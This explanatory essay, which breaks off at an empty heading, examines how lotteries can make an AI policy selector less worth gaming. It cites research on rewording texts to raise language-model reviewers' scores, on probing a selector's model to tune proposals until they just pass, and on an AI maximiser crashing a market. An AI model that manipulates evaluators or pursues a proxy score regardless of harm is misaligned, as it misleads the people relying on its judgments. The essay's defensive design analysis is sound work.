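# Using lotteries to make an AI policy selector less worth gaming

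## An AI that picks among proposed policies, and why proposers game it

A policy selector is an AI system that scores proposed policies against a set of criteria and picks one or more for adoption. A city might use one to choose among residents' plans for a vacant site, or a ministry might use one to sift ideas for shortening hospital waiting lists. The people or groups who submit policies, called proposers, gain something if the selector picks theirs, such as a contract or a rule that suits their business. They know the criteria because the organisers published them, or they can guess them from past winners. In the simplest design, called the top-score rule, the policy with the highest score always wins, which gives every proposer a reason to write for the score instead of for the public good.

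One way to weaken proposers' reason to write for the score is to choose partly by chance, so that extra points improve a proposal's odds by less. Whether a lottery is worthwhile depends on how strongly the contest rewards writing for the score and how informative the score was about the policies to begin with.

### Why people write the menu

There is an old argument in AI safety against letting an AI write the policies it chooses among. A system that searches everything it could do for the highest-scoring option will tend to find options its designers never thought to rule out. *New paper* (2015), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, gives the example of a system whose only goal is to win money on the stock market, even if it crashes the market in the process. Public policy is harder still, since nobody has a formula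 for social welfare. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) constructs a decision rule that is mathematically guaranteed to get close to the best achievable welfare, but the rule needs a very accurate model of the world. The paper concludes that a rule which only maximises "a dubious approximation of social welfare" is unlikely to become a primary tool for social decisions. It suggests instead using the approximation to restrict another decision-maker's choices to safe ones.

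Limiting the AI to a menu that people write is a similar restriction. Taylor's quantilizer shows how such a restriction can help. A quantilizer takes a trusted collection of options, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction instead of taking the highest-scoring one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the appeal with an example about apples. If only one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected the apples one by one. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is disastrous in a way the score misses. A random pick from the top-scoring tenth is then disastrous at most 1% of the time, even if every disastrous proposal is in that tenth.

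*Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where trusted collections come from, which matters for a policy selector. The invented disaster rate of one in 1,000 applied to proposals that people wrote with no particular machine in mind. Once the organisers announce the selector, some people will submit proposals they would not otherwise have written, designed to exploit whatever the score misses. People still write the proposals, but the collection is no longer a fair sample of what people think is good policy. If the disaster rate rises to one in 20, also an invented figure, the same bound rises to 50%, which offers very little protection.

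### Improving, presenting and gaming

Suppose a proposer has a plan for a bus lane and a week until the deadline. They could use the week to improve the plan, for example by checking the traffic figures, finding that the lane blocks an ambulance route, and moving it. They could also rewrite a muddled summary to make clear what the plan does. Or, because fairness is one of the criteria, they could add assurances about fairness that nothing in the plan supports. This last option is gaming, which means raising a proposal's score without making the policy better.

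A clearer write-up leaves a policy unchanged but can bring its score closer to what the policy deserves, which helps the selector choose better. Once the score matches what the policy deserves, any further polish is gaming, but an outsider can rarely tell when that point has been reached. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records on AI in academic publishing, notes that when a paper's score rises while its scientific content stays fixed, the rise shows that the evaluator is sensitive to wording, but not whether the author clarified or manipulated. The difficulty of telling the two apart would also make a ban on gaming hard to enforce, which is one argument for reducing the benefit of gaming instead.

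Trattner and LaRosa (2026) argue in *AI exposes what grant review really measures* that polished prose in grant applications is becoming less informative as applicants turn to AI. They add that the researchers who write convincing proposals are not always the ones who can carry out the work. Geraint Rees, a vice-provost at University College London, calls the effect "quality compression" in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026). He says the weakest applications are improving while the best are not, so funders struggle to tell excellent ideas from passable ones.

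This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure that tracks something people care about tends to stop tracking it once they use the measure to make choices. Choosing by the measure favours whatever raises it, including things that have nothing to do with what people care about.

Keeping the criteria secret gives limited protection, because proposers can infer much of what a secret rubric rewards from past winners. *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), describes AI agents that applicants can train on a funder's criteria and past winning bids. (Easier writing also means more entries; applications to 12 funders rose 57% between 2022 and 2025.) Rees fears that such a contest will end up measuring how well agents simulate what funders rewarded in the past. This forecast, which has yet to be confirmed, applies Goodhart's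 law to grants.

### AI selection already happens

Research grants are the nearest real case with quantitative data, though they are not public policies. People submit proposals, a funder scores them against stated criteria, and the winners get money.

CRANE is a British network of cybersecurity researchers funded by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's public research funder. In its June call for pilot projects, CRANE (2026) offered about £580,000 in total and up to £50,000 per project. It listed seven assessment criteria, including deliverability and value for money, and told applicants that it might use AI tools in the initial assessment, with a human panel making the final ranking. In late September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that CRANE had used AI to reject half the applications before any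 human saw them. Academics objected loudly, and by 5 October CRANE had committed to reassessing every application, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

The dispute was about whether a human should read every bid, but how much applicants knew beforehand matters more for gaming. More than six weeks before the deadline, they had the criteria and a warning that a machine might read their bids first. A proposer needs little else to start gaming, whether or not any of these applicants did. The tool's role also matters, because it eliminated bids rather than choosing winners. If it cut by score, the reward for gaming was in the middle of the ranking, where a bid that rose from just below halfway to just above it gained a human reading. A strong bid that rose from the top fifth to the top tenth gained nothing at that stage. Any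 hard cutoff concentrates the reward for gaming around the cutoff, wherever the funder sets it.

UKRI itself is moving more slowly. In September 2026 it announced eight changes to how it assesses grants, one of which is to explore AI-assisted assessment. It will begin with a trial that compares an AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. This is a sensible first step, but it can reveal little about gaming, because the applicants were writing for human readers. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that a test on a fixed set of papers can overstate how reliable an AI reviewer will be once authors can observe it, query it and adapt.

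### What the scores are worth

The best available study of machine scoring of grants has the same limit. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run offline) score 2,267 applications to two UK research councils, all from calls in 2023. They compared each model's ranking of the applications with the ranking implied by the original reviewers' scores, using a rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

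When the researchers averaged ten scores per application from the best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, the result correlated at 0.26 with the average score of several human reviewers. Against single reviewers, the model's correlation was 0.19, lower than the 0.24 between two human reviewers of the same application. The 0.26 is higher because an average of several reviewers' scores is less noisy than one reviewer's score. The gap between model and humans was wider for members of the funding panels, with whom the model correlated at 0.14, while the panellists correlated with one another at 0.38.

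These were medium-sized models reading only two sections of each application, so a stronger model with the full text might well do better. Thelwall and colleagues calculate that choosing whichever of two applications these models preferred would match the reviewers' average verdict between 57% and 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

Adding a lottery to a selector this weak might do little harm, but Thelwall and colleagues suggest that AI scoring might instead replace the random selection some funders already use, because even a weak score carries more information than a draw. Their argument is reasonable as long as applicants write for people, but it weakens once applicants write for the model, a danger the paper mentions in its conclusions.

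There is good evidence that rewriting a text for a language-model judge can raise its score. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) took 60 papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference and had AI reviewers score them before and after automated rewording, with no new experiments. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 on a scale from 1 to 10. Some of that gain may be legitimate, since, as they acknowledge, AI can make a paper more readable. But the changes were mostly stylistic, and the more substantial edits mostly added interpretations that the results did not support.

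A gain of less than half a point matters because machine scores bunch together. In the grant study, Gemma's combined scores had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.35 on a six-point scale, depending on the call, against more than 0.8 for the reviewers. On that shorter scale, the 0.45-point gain becomes 0.25. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would lift a proposal from the middle of the field to roughly the 76th to 84th percentile. The exact percentiles are unreliable because this calculation combines two studies with different models and different kinds of document. The general conclusion, that a small gain can move a proposal past many others when scores are close together, is safer.

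Applicants have always played to human reviewers' biases, but Baumann and colleagues argue that human errors vary from one reviewer to the next. A proposal worded to win over one reviewer may not persuade another, and averaging their scores cancels some of the errors. In their tests, a single approach to rewording raised scores across different AI models. A proposer facing an AI selector can therefore learn what works once and use it again in the next contest.

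### One hundred proposals, one winner

The calculations from here on use a single example. A selector receives 100 proposals and adopts one. Adoption gives the proposer a private gain of 100 units, regardless of how much, if at all, the policy benefits the public.

Selection probability is the chance that the selector chooses a particular proposal, given all the scores. Under the top-score rule, it is 1 for the leader and 0 for the other 99. The payoff from gaming is the rise in selection probability times the value of being chosen, minus the cost of gaming. If the second-place proposal is a tenth of a point behind, gaming that adds slightly more than a tenth moves its proposer from nothing to 100 units, so it is worthwhile at any cost below 100. The leader has the same reason to game in order to stay ahead. Real proposers write before they know anyone's score, so they are less certain what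 a small increase will do, but it can still decide whether they are chosen.

At the other extreme, the selector could ignore the scores and draw one of the 100 proposals with equal chances. Each proposer then has a 1% chance, worth one unit, whatever they submit. This removes the reason to game the selector, but also the reason to improve the policy, and on average the draw adopts a middling proposal. A useful design has to fall between these extremes.

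Organisers can randomise the final pick, the criteria or the choice of judges. With a random final pick, the selector scores every proposal and then holds a draw, using the scores to decide which proposals enter or what odds each one gets. With random criteria, proposers know all the possible criteria, but the organisers draw the ones that will count, or their weights, only after submissions close. With random judges, the organisers draw the models or people who do the scoring from a larger pool, so that a proposer cannot write for one known reader. The benefit of random judges depends on how much the judges differ. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores correlated with one another at 0.49 and with human scores at only 0.15, so a pool of only language models may provide fewer independent opinions than its size suggests.

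## Working out what gaming is worth and how chance lowers it

Written as a formula, the payoff from gaming shows what organisers could change to make gaming less worthwhile:

> payoff from gaming = rise in selection probability × value of being chosen − cost of gaming

Under the top-score rule, gaming is worth up to 100 units to a runner-up who can overtake the leader, but nothing to a proposer who can only climb from 60th place to 40th.

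For proposers who don't yet know where they stand, the payoff is somewhere in between. Suppose the 100 proposals look equally promising beforehand, and their scores will follow a bell curve as narrow as that of Gemma's scores in the grant study by Thelwall and colleagues. One proposer adds a quarter of a point by rewording, roughly the gain that Baumann and colleagues measured. If nobody else does the same, that proposer's chance of winning rises from 1% to between 5% and 8%, which is worth 4 to 7 units.

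If rewording costs half a unit, every proposer has a reason to do it. Once all 100 proposals have gained the same quarter of a point, each again has a 1% chance of winning, and the proposers have together spent 50 units, half the value of the prize. Nobody benefits from stopping alone, because a proposal without rewording among 99 reworded ones wins only about 0.1% of the time. Its proposer loses 0.9 units of expected value to save half a unit.

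Organisers can deter gaming by checking claims and penalising false ones, but only where a check can tell gaming from honest polish. They usually can't change the value of being chosen. A lottery reduces how much gaming raises the chance of selection, and the formula gives the largest increase they can allow before gaming becomes worthwhile.

### Raising the bar

Strategic classification is the branch of computer science that studies how to accept or reject people who know the decision rule and can alter their data. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem with school admissions. The number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, so an admissions algorithm could usefully count them until parents find out and buy books nobody reads.

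Their model is a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and Contestant, after seeing it, may change their data at a cost. Contestant wants to be accepted while keeping that cost down. Jury wants to accept the people whose original data qualified them, and because it moves first, it can plan for Contestant's response.

The obvious response to gaming is to raise the threshold. Suppose pupils from homes with at least 100 books are promising, and a family will buy up to 20 extra books to get a school place. A threshold of 100 would admit every family that started with 80 or more, so the school could raise it to 120, which only families that started with at least 100 would reach. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for learning rules that allow for gaming, which works for a broad class of cost functions. In tests on spam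 reviews from a Brazilian social network, it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimate of the costs was only roughly right.

Raising the bar has two drawbacks. Families who already deserved a place have to buy up to 20 useless books. And if books become cheap enough, the bar has to be set at more books than any home could hold, so it can no longer separate deserving families from the rest.

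### A rule that nobody gains by gaming

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, let Jury accept people with a probability instead of a plain yes or no. They write f(x) for the chance of acceptance at score x, and c(x, x′) for the cost of moving a score from x to x′. Costs are in units of the value of acceptance, so a cost of 1 is as much as acceptance is worth. Nobody has a reason to move if, for every pair of scores,

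> f(x′) − f(x) ≤ c(x, x′)

This is the payoff formula again, with the value of being chosen set to 1. The left side is the gain from a move, and the right side is the loss. Such a limit on how much selection probabilities can change when a score changes by a given amount is a smoothness condition called a Lipschitz condition.

Their main theorem is that, for what they call simple cost functions, some rule that meets this condition is at least as efficient as any other rule. A cost function is simple if costs are never negative, lowering a score is free, and going straight to a higher score never costs more than getting there in stages. Efficiency means accuracy minus the effort spent on gaming, counting only the effort of qualified people.

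The proof starts with any acceptance rule. For each score, the best net result a person there could get by gaming is the chance of acceptance at their best destination minus the effort of getting there. A new rule gives them a chance of acceptance equal to that net result at the score they started with, so they no longer have a reason to move. Qualified people may be accepted less often than before, but they save at least as much in effort as they lose in chances, and unqualified people are accepted no more often, so efficiency can't have fallen.

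Braverman and Garg illustrate the waste with scores from 1 to 100, where people are qualified at 50 or above, acceptance is worth 1, and each extra point uses up a third of that value. A bar at 50 would let in people at 48 and 49, who need at most two points. A bar at 52 keeps them out, since even someone at 49 would use up the full value of acceptance to reach it and gain nothing. This bar makes no mistakes, but people at 50 and 51 have to use up two-thirds and one-third of the value to reach it. With one person at each score, the waste adds up to 1, so the efficiency is 99%.

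Another rule raises the acceptance probability by a third per point. It rejects everyone up to 48, accepts one-third of the time at 49 and two-thirds of the time at 50, and accepts everyone from 51. An extra point is worth exactly the effort it takes, so nobody wastes effort raising their score. The rule wrongly accepts the person at 49 a third of the time and wrongly rejects the person at 50 a third of the time. It therefore makes two-thirds of a mistake on average, for an efficiency of 99.3%.

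The lottery wins, but narrowly, and only because wasted effort counts. An organiser who cared about nothing except accepting the right people would keep the bar at 52. Braverman and Garg note that their theorem fails if a unit of wasted effort counts for less than a unit of accuracy. (It also assumes that Jury sticks to the published probabilities after seeing that nobody has gamed.)

The case for chance is stronger when the selector cannot raise the score it requires. In another of their examples, there are only two possible scores, each held by half the people, and a person loses 0.5 by moving from the lower to the higher. Every fixed rule then treats everyone alike and is right half the time. Always accepting high scorers and accepting low scorers half the time removes the reason to move and is right 75% of the time.

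### What happens when gaming gets cheaper

If the cost in the 100-point example falls from a third to 0.02 per point, acceptance is worth 50 points of gaming, so the bar has to be at 99 to keep out the person at 49. This bar still produces no mistakes, but everyone from 50 to 98 has to game their way up to it. Their wasted effort adds up to 24.5, and efficiency falls to 75.5%.

Under the sloped rule, the chance of selection can rise by only 0.02 per point, so it needs 50 points to go from zero to one. It could be zero at a score of 25, one-half at 50 and one at 75. Nobody games this rule, but it now decides by lottery for about half the people and makes an average of 12.5 mistakes per 100, for an efficiency of 87.5%. It now does much better than the raised bar, although both do worse than when gaming was harder. Braverman and Garg prove that, in general, making gaming easier never raises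 the best achievable efficiency and can lower it.

The raised bar stops working when faking costs slightly less than 0.02 per point, because it is then worthwhile for someone at 49 to fake a score of 100. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024), in *Score-based mechanisms*, find the same limit in a more general model of approval decisions. A raised threshold approves exactly the right people as long as faking a top score costs a borderline candidate more than approval is worth. Once it costs less, no rule can do so.

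If gaining each point uses resources worth 0.001, climbing the whole scale uses less than a tenth of what acceptance is worth. A fixed cutoff then accepts either everyone or no one. A rule that leaves nobody a reason to game can give the best score a chance of acceptance at most 9.9 percentage points higher than the worst, which is close to a lottery with equal odds.

A policy selector with one place to fill has to flatten its rule much further, because its 100 selection probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose the proposals' scores are spread evenly from 1 to 100 and gaming costs one unit per point. Since adoption is worth 100 units, each point can add at most one percentage point to a proposal's chance. The steepest schedule that satisfies this gives the top scorer 13.6%, gives each lower score one percentage point less, and runs out after 14 proposals. (If someone did move up, the selector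 would have to scale all the chances down slightly to keep the total at 1, which makes the move a little less attractive.)

How fast might that cost fall? Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the cost of gaming fell at the same rate, the steepest safe schedule would change like this:

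| | Cost of gaming one point | Top scorer's chance | Proposals with any chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 unit | 13.6% | 14 |
| After one year | 0.077 units | 3.9% | 51 |
| After two years | 0.006 units | 1.3% | 100 |

After two years even the lowest scorer has a 0.7% chance, and the selector might almost as well ignore the scores.

The table probably overstates how fast the cost of gaming falls. Roodman and Bye measured prices on benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess, but gaming a policy selector takes more than computing power, because someone still has to find out what the selector rewards and risk being caught. They also find that prices fall fastest just after AI first reaches a level of performance, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Fluent rewording is an old ability by now, so the slower rate may fit it better, and at that rate the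 top scorer would still have a 3.0% chance after two years. At either rate, a schedule that made gaming pointless when the organisers designed it will become too steep, and they will have to estimate the cost again before each contest.

They also have to set the slope to deter the proposer who can game the selector at the lowest cost. A schedule that deters a residents' group writing its proposal at weekends may not deter a consultancy that has worked out what the selector tends to pick and sells the same trick to ten clients.

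### Choosing at random among the strongest

Braverman and Garg model a decision-maker who judges people one at a time and can accept any number of them. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (2026) deals with many contestants competing for something scarce. It finds that the gap between a winner-takes-all contest and the best possible contest does not close as the number of contestants grows, provided the organiser gives some weight to the contestants' welfare. The best contest does better by randomising among a small group with the highest scores. These people would otherwise have fought hardest, so a draw among them saves a lot of effort, and because they are all strong, choosing the wrong one does little damage.

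This suggests that a selector can get much of the benefit from a limited amount of chance near the top. Such a draw doesn't necessarily remove all gaming, because proposers just outside the group still have a reason to get into it.

*Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning* (2008) studies when a lottery is better than competition, in settings where people can show how much they want something only by wasting money or effort. If their valuations are not too unequal, as with a bell curve, an equal-chance lottery is best because the waste outweighs the benefit of learning who wants the prize most. If a few people value the prize vastly more than the rest, it can be better to let them compete. This second case is less persuasive for public policy, because the proposer who most wants to win may not have the best policy. In the running example, everyone values adoption at 100 units, so a contest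 in wasted effort would reveal nothing.

### What cheap writing did to a hiring market

Employers may give less weight to tailored writing once it takes little effort to produce. In April 2023 the online labour platform Freelancer.com gave some of its workers a tool that wrote a cover letter tailored to the job at one click. Employers could not see who had used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, followed more than 5 million applications and found that the correlation between how tailored a letter was and whether the employer got in touch fell by 52% after the launch. It also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%.

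Tailoring was more than gaming before language models spread. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied the same platform and found that workers who put more effort into their applications in that period were more likely to finish the job successfully. A well-tailored application was good evidence because it took effort to write, and that effort was easier for abler workers. In a simulated market where written applications carry no information, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

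The simulation may overstate what has happened so far, since Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or the number of jobs workers completed. But a policy selector that reads only text is in a worse position than these employers, who could rely on reputations and prices instead.

### Committing to respond less

Employers on Freelancer.com gave letters less weight after the letters had become less informative. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, argue that employers in this position should cut the weight further than the evidence seems to justify, and commit to the lower weight in advance. Their argument doesn't assume that the person choosing the weight cares about wasted effort, so it applies even to the organiser who wanted to keep the bar at 52.

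In their model a designer wants to match an award y, such as the size of a scholarship, to a person's true quality η. The designer sees only a score x and sets the award as βx plus a constant, where β is the weight on the score. People inflate their scores in proportion to that weight:

> x = η + mβγ

Here m is how easy the score is to manipulate and γ is the person's gaming ability. Because γ varies from person to person, the designer can't correct for inflation by subtracting the same amount from every score. A high score might reflect high quality or gaming ability, and the larger β is, the more it reflects gaming ability.

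Frankel and Kartik work through an example in which m is 1 and quality and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated. A naive designer, who expects no gaming, sets β at 1. A designer who keeps re-estimating the best weight from the latest scores settles at 0.68, where the weight is right for the scores it produces. The best weight to commit to is 0.59. With the constant set to correct for average inflation, their formula gives an average squared error of (1 − β)² + β⁴ in this example. The naive rule has an error of 1, the same as ignoring the scores. The error is 0.32 at a weight of 0.68 and 0.29 at 0.59.

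The last step brings a modest gain. At 0.68 the designer is already using the scores as well as possible, so lowering the weight slightly does almost no harm. It also reduces gaming, which makes the scores more informative. As manipulation gets easier, the best weight falls towards zero, as the slope does in Braverman and Garg's model.

Making gaming easier need not worsen this particular problem if it also makes gaming more equal. Cui and colleagues found that the AI tool increased tailoring most for workers whose earlier letters were least tailored, although only workers on the paid plans that included the tool could use it. If gaming inflated everyone's scores equally, a selector could correct for it, at least until many proposals reached the top of the scale. The effort proposers put into gaming would still be wasted.

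Whether flattening the rule helps depends on what people do to raise their scores. Frankel and Kartik assume that all of this effort is gaming, and they point out that their advice could reverse if the designer values the effort itself. In *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms* (2023), applicants invest in actually becoming better, and the best rule is a pass mark with no randomness. When a higher score adds less to the chance of selection, a proposer also has less reason to use the week before the deadline to check the traffic figures. Organisers who flatten the rule should therefore have some reason to think that the extra effort would mostly have gone into gaming.

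### When a flatter rule needs a lottery

Frankel and Kartik's flatter rule makes the award depend less on the score without using chance. This works for awards that can be a little larger or smaller, such as scholarships and interest rates. A ministry with money for hospital pilots could do something similar by giving the highest-scoring idea a somewhat bigger trial than the next one. Dividing the money this way stops working when the shares become too small to be useful, since half the money for a pilot may not be enough to run even a smaller one.

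When a choice is indivisible, such as whether a city builds a market hall on its only vacant site, only the probability of being chosen can rise gradually with the score, so a flatter rule has to be a lottery.

Organisers can also reduce gaming without a lottery by giving less weight to the criteria that are easiest to fake. For the bus lane, they could give more weight to traffic figures that the city can check and less to assurances about fairness. This is worth doing anyway, but Cui and colleagues warn that relying on track records may favour established workers over newcomers, and it could likewise disadvantage a residents' group with no past projects. Changing the weights also doesn't remove the jump at the top of the ranking. Under the top-score rule, a tenth of a point on the remaining criteria can still be worth 100 units.

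## Drawing lots among proposals above a threshold

The simplest lottery for a policy selector is a threshold lottery, an equal-chance draw among all the proposals that pass a set standard. First, the selector scores each proposal and rejects any that break the rules or fail a factual check. Next, the organisers apply the lottery line, which is the share of proposals that qualify for the draw. They can fix that share directly or set a pass mark that determines it. Finally, the draw is held without regard to the qualifying proposals' scores.

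In the running example, a lottery line of 10% puts ten of the 100 proposals into the draw. Each has a 10% chance of adoption, worth 10 units to its proposer, and the other 90 have no chance.

### Two tiers or three

Research funders already use draws like this. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, trace the practice to New Zealand's Health Research Council, which began using it in 2013. The council has two tiers, rejecting proposals below a quality threshold and entering the rest in the draw. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses three tiers. It accepts the strongest proposals outright, rejects the weakest and draws lots among those in between.

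The extra tier guarantees the best proposals a place, but it also creates a second threshold to game. Suppose a ministry can fund ten hospital pilots from 100 ideas. It accepts the top five and draws the other five from the next 20, which gives each of those 20 a 25% chance. If a place is worth 100 units, moving from 26th to 25th is worth 25 units, and moving from sixth to fifth is worth 75. A plain draw for all ten places among the same 25 ideas would have only one threshold, and crossing it would be worth 40 units.

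Three tiers are of no use to a selector with only one place to fill, because if it accepts a proposal outright, no place is left to draw lots for.

### Why people spend less on a draw

The best-known analysis of threshold lotteries is a model of research funding. In *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2019), Gross and Bergstrom start from the observation that funders value proposals only as a way to find good research, so the time scientists spend writing them is mostly wasted.

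In their model each scientist has a project of value v and chooses how strong a proposal to write. They call the strength x. A stronger proposal costs more to prepare, and a good project is easier to write up well than a poor one. The payline p is the share of proposals that the funder finally supports, and the lottery line q is the share that qualifies for the draw. An applicant who qualifies therefore wins with probability p/q, and chooses x to make this as large as possible:

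> payoff = (p/q) × (v + v₀) × chance of qualifying − cost of preparation

Here v₀ is a private reward for winning, such as a promotion, that is worth nothing to the funder. The cost is net of whatever the applicant gains by thinking the project through. In an ordinary contest, everyone who qualifies wins, so p/q is 1.

The formula shows that a draw is a contest with payline q and a smaller prize, a ticket worth p/q of a grant. Since every applicant's prize shrinks in the same proportion, they all cut their spending in that proportion, and their ranking stays the same.

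An appendix to Gross and Bergstrom's 2018 preprint explains the scaling by considering the applicant who only just qualifies. If reviewers make no mistakes, everyone above the line has to write a proposal strong enough that applicants just below it would lose by matching it. Those applicants would spend up to the value of a lottery ticket to get in, so if a ticket is worth a third as much, a third of the spending is enough to keep them out. Only q determines which applicant is at the line.

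If the lottery line is 45% and the payline is 15%, each applicant who qualifies has a one-in-three chance of funding, so the effort spent preparing proposals falls to a third of what it would be in a contest with a 45% payline. The number of funded projects also falls to a third, so the effort per funded project is unchanged. Gross and Bergstrom measure efficiency as the average value of a funded project minus the effort wasted per funded project. By that measure, the lottery is exactly as efficient as the 45% contest. The same would be true with a payline of 5% or 30%, because efficiency depends only on the lottery line.

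A funder with money for only 15% of projects can't run the 45% contest, though. Its alternative to a lottery is a contest with a 15% payline, which picks better projects but takes much more effort. Gross and Bergstrom acknowledge that a lottery lowers the average value of what the funder supports.

The table applies their formulas for error-free reviewers to their main example, in which project values run from 0.25 to 1 and good projects are rarer than poor ones. The last column adds a private reward of 0.25 for winning.

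| | Average value of a funded project | Effort wasted per funded project | Net value | Net value with private reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, top 1% funded | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.19 |
| Contest, top 15% funded | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| Draw among the top 10% | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.15 | −0.08 |
| Draw among the top 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

Moving from the 15% contest to the draw among the top 45% lowers the average value by 18% and the waste by 39%. The first row is the closest to a policy selector with 100 proposals and one place, and there the wasted effort cancels out nearly all the value. The private reward increases the waste because applicants work harder for it without changing who wins. People who propose public policies often have little to gain besides that reward.

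Gross and Bergstrom say that they did not take their example values from data. By the same accounting, a draw among everyone, with no proposals to write, would have a net value of 0.50, which is higher than every row in the table. This is because the worst project in the example is still worth a quarter of the best, and because nobody new enters when people can do so without a proposal. Some public policies do harm, so a policy selector has more reason to screen than the funder in the example does.

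Reviewers' mistakes also make contests less wasteful than the table suggests. If reviewers struggle to tell excellent proposals apart, the strongest applicants gain little from polishing theirs further, so they stop sooner. Gross and Bergstrom find that even a contest with a single winner can be worth running in that case.

A bigger problem for a policy selector is that good projects get stronger proposals only when their authors have more to gain or can write them up more easily. In the running example, everyone has the same to gain, so if AI also makes a persuasive proposal equally easy for everyone to write, the scores no longer separate good policies from bad. The lottery would still save effort, but the proposals above the threshold would be no better than the rest.

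Shortening the application form is an obvious alternative to a lottery, but it may not reduce the effort applicants put in. Gross and Bergstrom point to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, where researchers spent more time on applications after the council halved their length in 2014. In the model, effort depends on the value and number of prizes, not on the length of the form.

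### Where the incentive goes

If the ten highest-scoring of 100 proposals enter the draw, each has a 10% chance of winning, so a proposal already in the top ten gains nothing from a higher score. The eleventh-placed proposal would gain 10 units by getting in, and the proposal it displaced would lose 10.

The draw therefore lowers the stake from 100 units to 10 and moves it to a more crowded part of the ranking. If scores follow the narrow bell curve assumed earlier, three to six proposals are typically within a quarter of a point of the leader, while around 18 to 28 are within a quarter of a point below the tenth-ranked proposal.

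This matters for proposers who don't know where they will rank. Under the top-score rule, gaining a quarter-point by rewording was worth 4 to 7 units if nobody else reworded. With a draw among ten, rewording raises a proposer's chance of winning from 1% to between 2.8% and 3.8%, which is worth about 2 to 3 units. That is less than half as much, but rewording costs only half a unit, so everyone still has a reason to do it.

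Rewording stops being worthwhile only when the pool holds somewhere between 50 and 60 of the 100 proposals. If everyone is already rewording, the pool must hold roughly 55 to 75 before any one proposer gains by stopping. A draw among a small pool of top proposals somewhat reduces gaming that takes a lot of effort, but does little about gaming that takes almost none.

*Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2021) studies the same pattern of effort in a model of college admissions where everyone above a cutoff has an equal chance of a place. Applicants just above the cutoff work hardest because they must do so to stay in the pool, even though a higher score within it wouldn't improve their chances. More able applicants further up need less effort to hold their position, and those below the cutoff make no effort.

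They also find that a wider pool always leaves applicants better off on average. Under fairly broad conditions, it gives more places to applicants from poorly resourced schools as well, which is relevant to the residents' group that has to compete with a consultancy. In their model the college is worse off because it gets weaker entrants and less effort, but they assume that the college values the effort. An organiser who thinks the effort is mostly gaming would not count the reduction in effort as a loss.

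Gaming concentrates at the threshold, so the strongest checks are needed there. Any proposal that passes has the same chance as the best one in the pool, so one harmful plan among ten wins 10% of the time. The checks can be fairly simple because they only have to establish whether a proposal belongs in the pool, not how it ranks there. A city that couldn't verify the traffic figures in 100 proposals could probably verify them in ten. If one fails, the next in line replaces it and is checked the same way.

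### What one point can do

The jump at the line also lets small accidents of scoring change candidates' chances a lot. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) illustrates this with eight candidates and two awards. The top candidate wins outright, and the next two draw lots for the second award. If one reviewer then gives the fourth candidate an extra point, that candidate joins the draw. Its chance rises from 0 to 1/3, and the chances of the other two in the draw fall from 1/2 to 1/3.

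They looked for the same effect in real reviews from two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation, selecting about 10% of the candidates each time. For each set of reviews, they searched for the one-point change to a single review that most affected some candidate's chance of selection. That change shifted the chance by 0.53 to 0.92 under the Swiss selection rule, and by 0.31 to 0.47 under MERIT, a newer method that the same researchers designed. If adoption is worth 100 units, a shift of 0.3 makes a one-point change in a review worth 30 units.

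These are worst cases, and most one-point changes would do much less. Goldberg and colleagues built both lotteries on a simple measure of uncertainty (how far a candidate's average moves when one reviewer drops out) instead of the Swiss foundation's own statistical model, so the figures test the selection rule more than the Swiss procedure as it runs. The top-score rule can also do worse, since a tiny change in score can move a candidate's chance of selection from 0 to 1.

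Shifts this large happen partly because a change in one proposal's score can also move the threshold. In their 2025 paper, Goldberg and colleagues construct a case in which the Swiss rule picks the top three of ten proposals outright, but a tiny drop in the third-placed proposal's estimate makes it fill all three places by an equal draw among the ten.

Whether a proposer can exploit the jump depends on what they know. A proposer who can't predict the pass mark gets only a modest rise in their average prospects, like the 2 to 3 units above. A consultancy that knows the pass mark and can run the selector's model on its own computers can keep revising a proposal until it just passes. Goldberg and colleagues propose replacing the jump with a chance of selection that rises gradually with the score.

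### A pass mark or a fixed share

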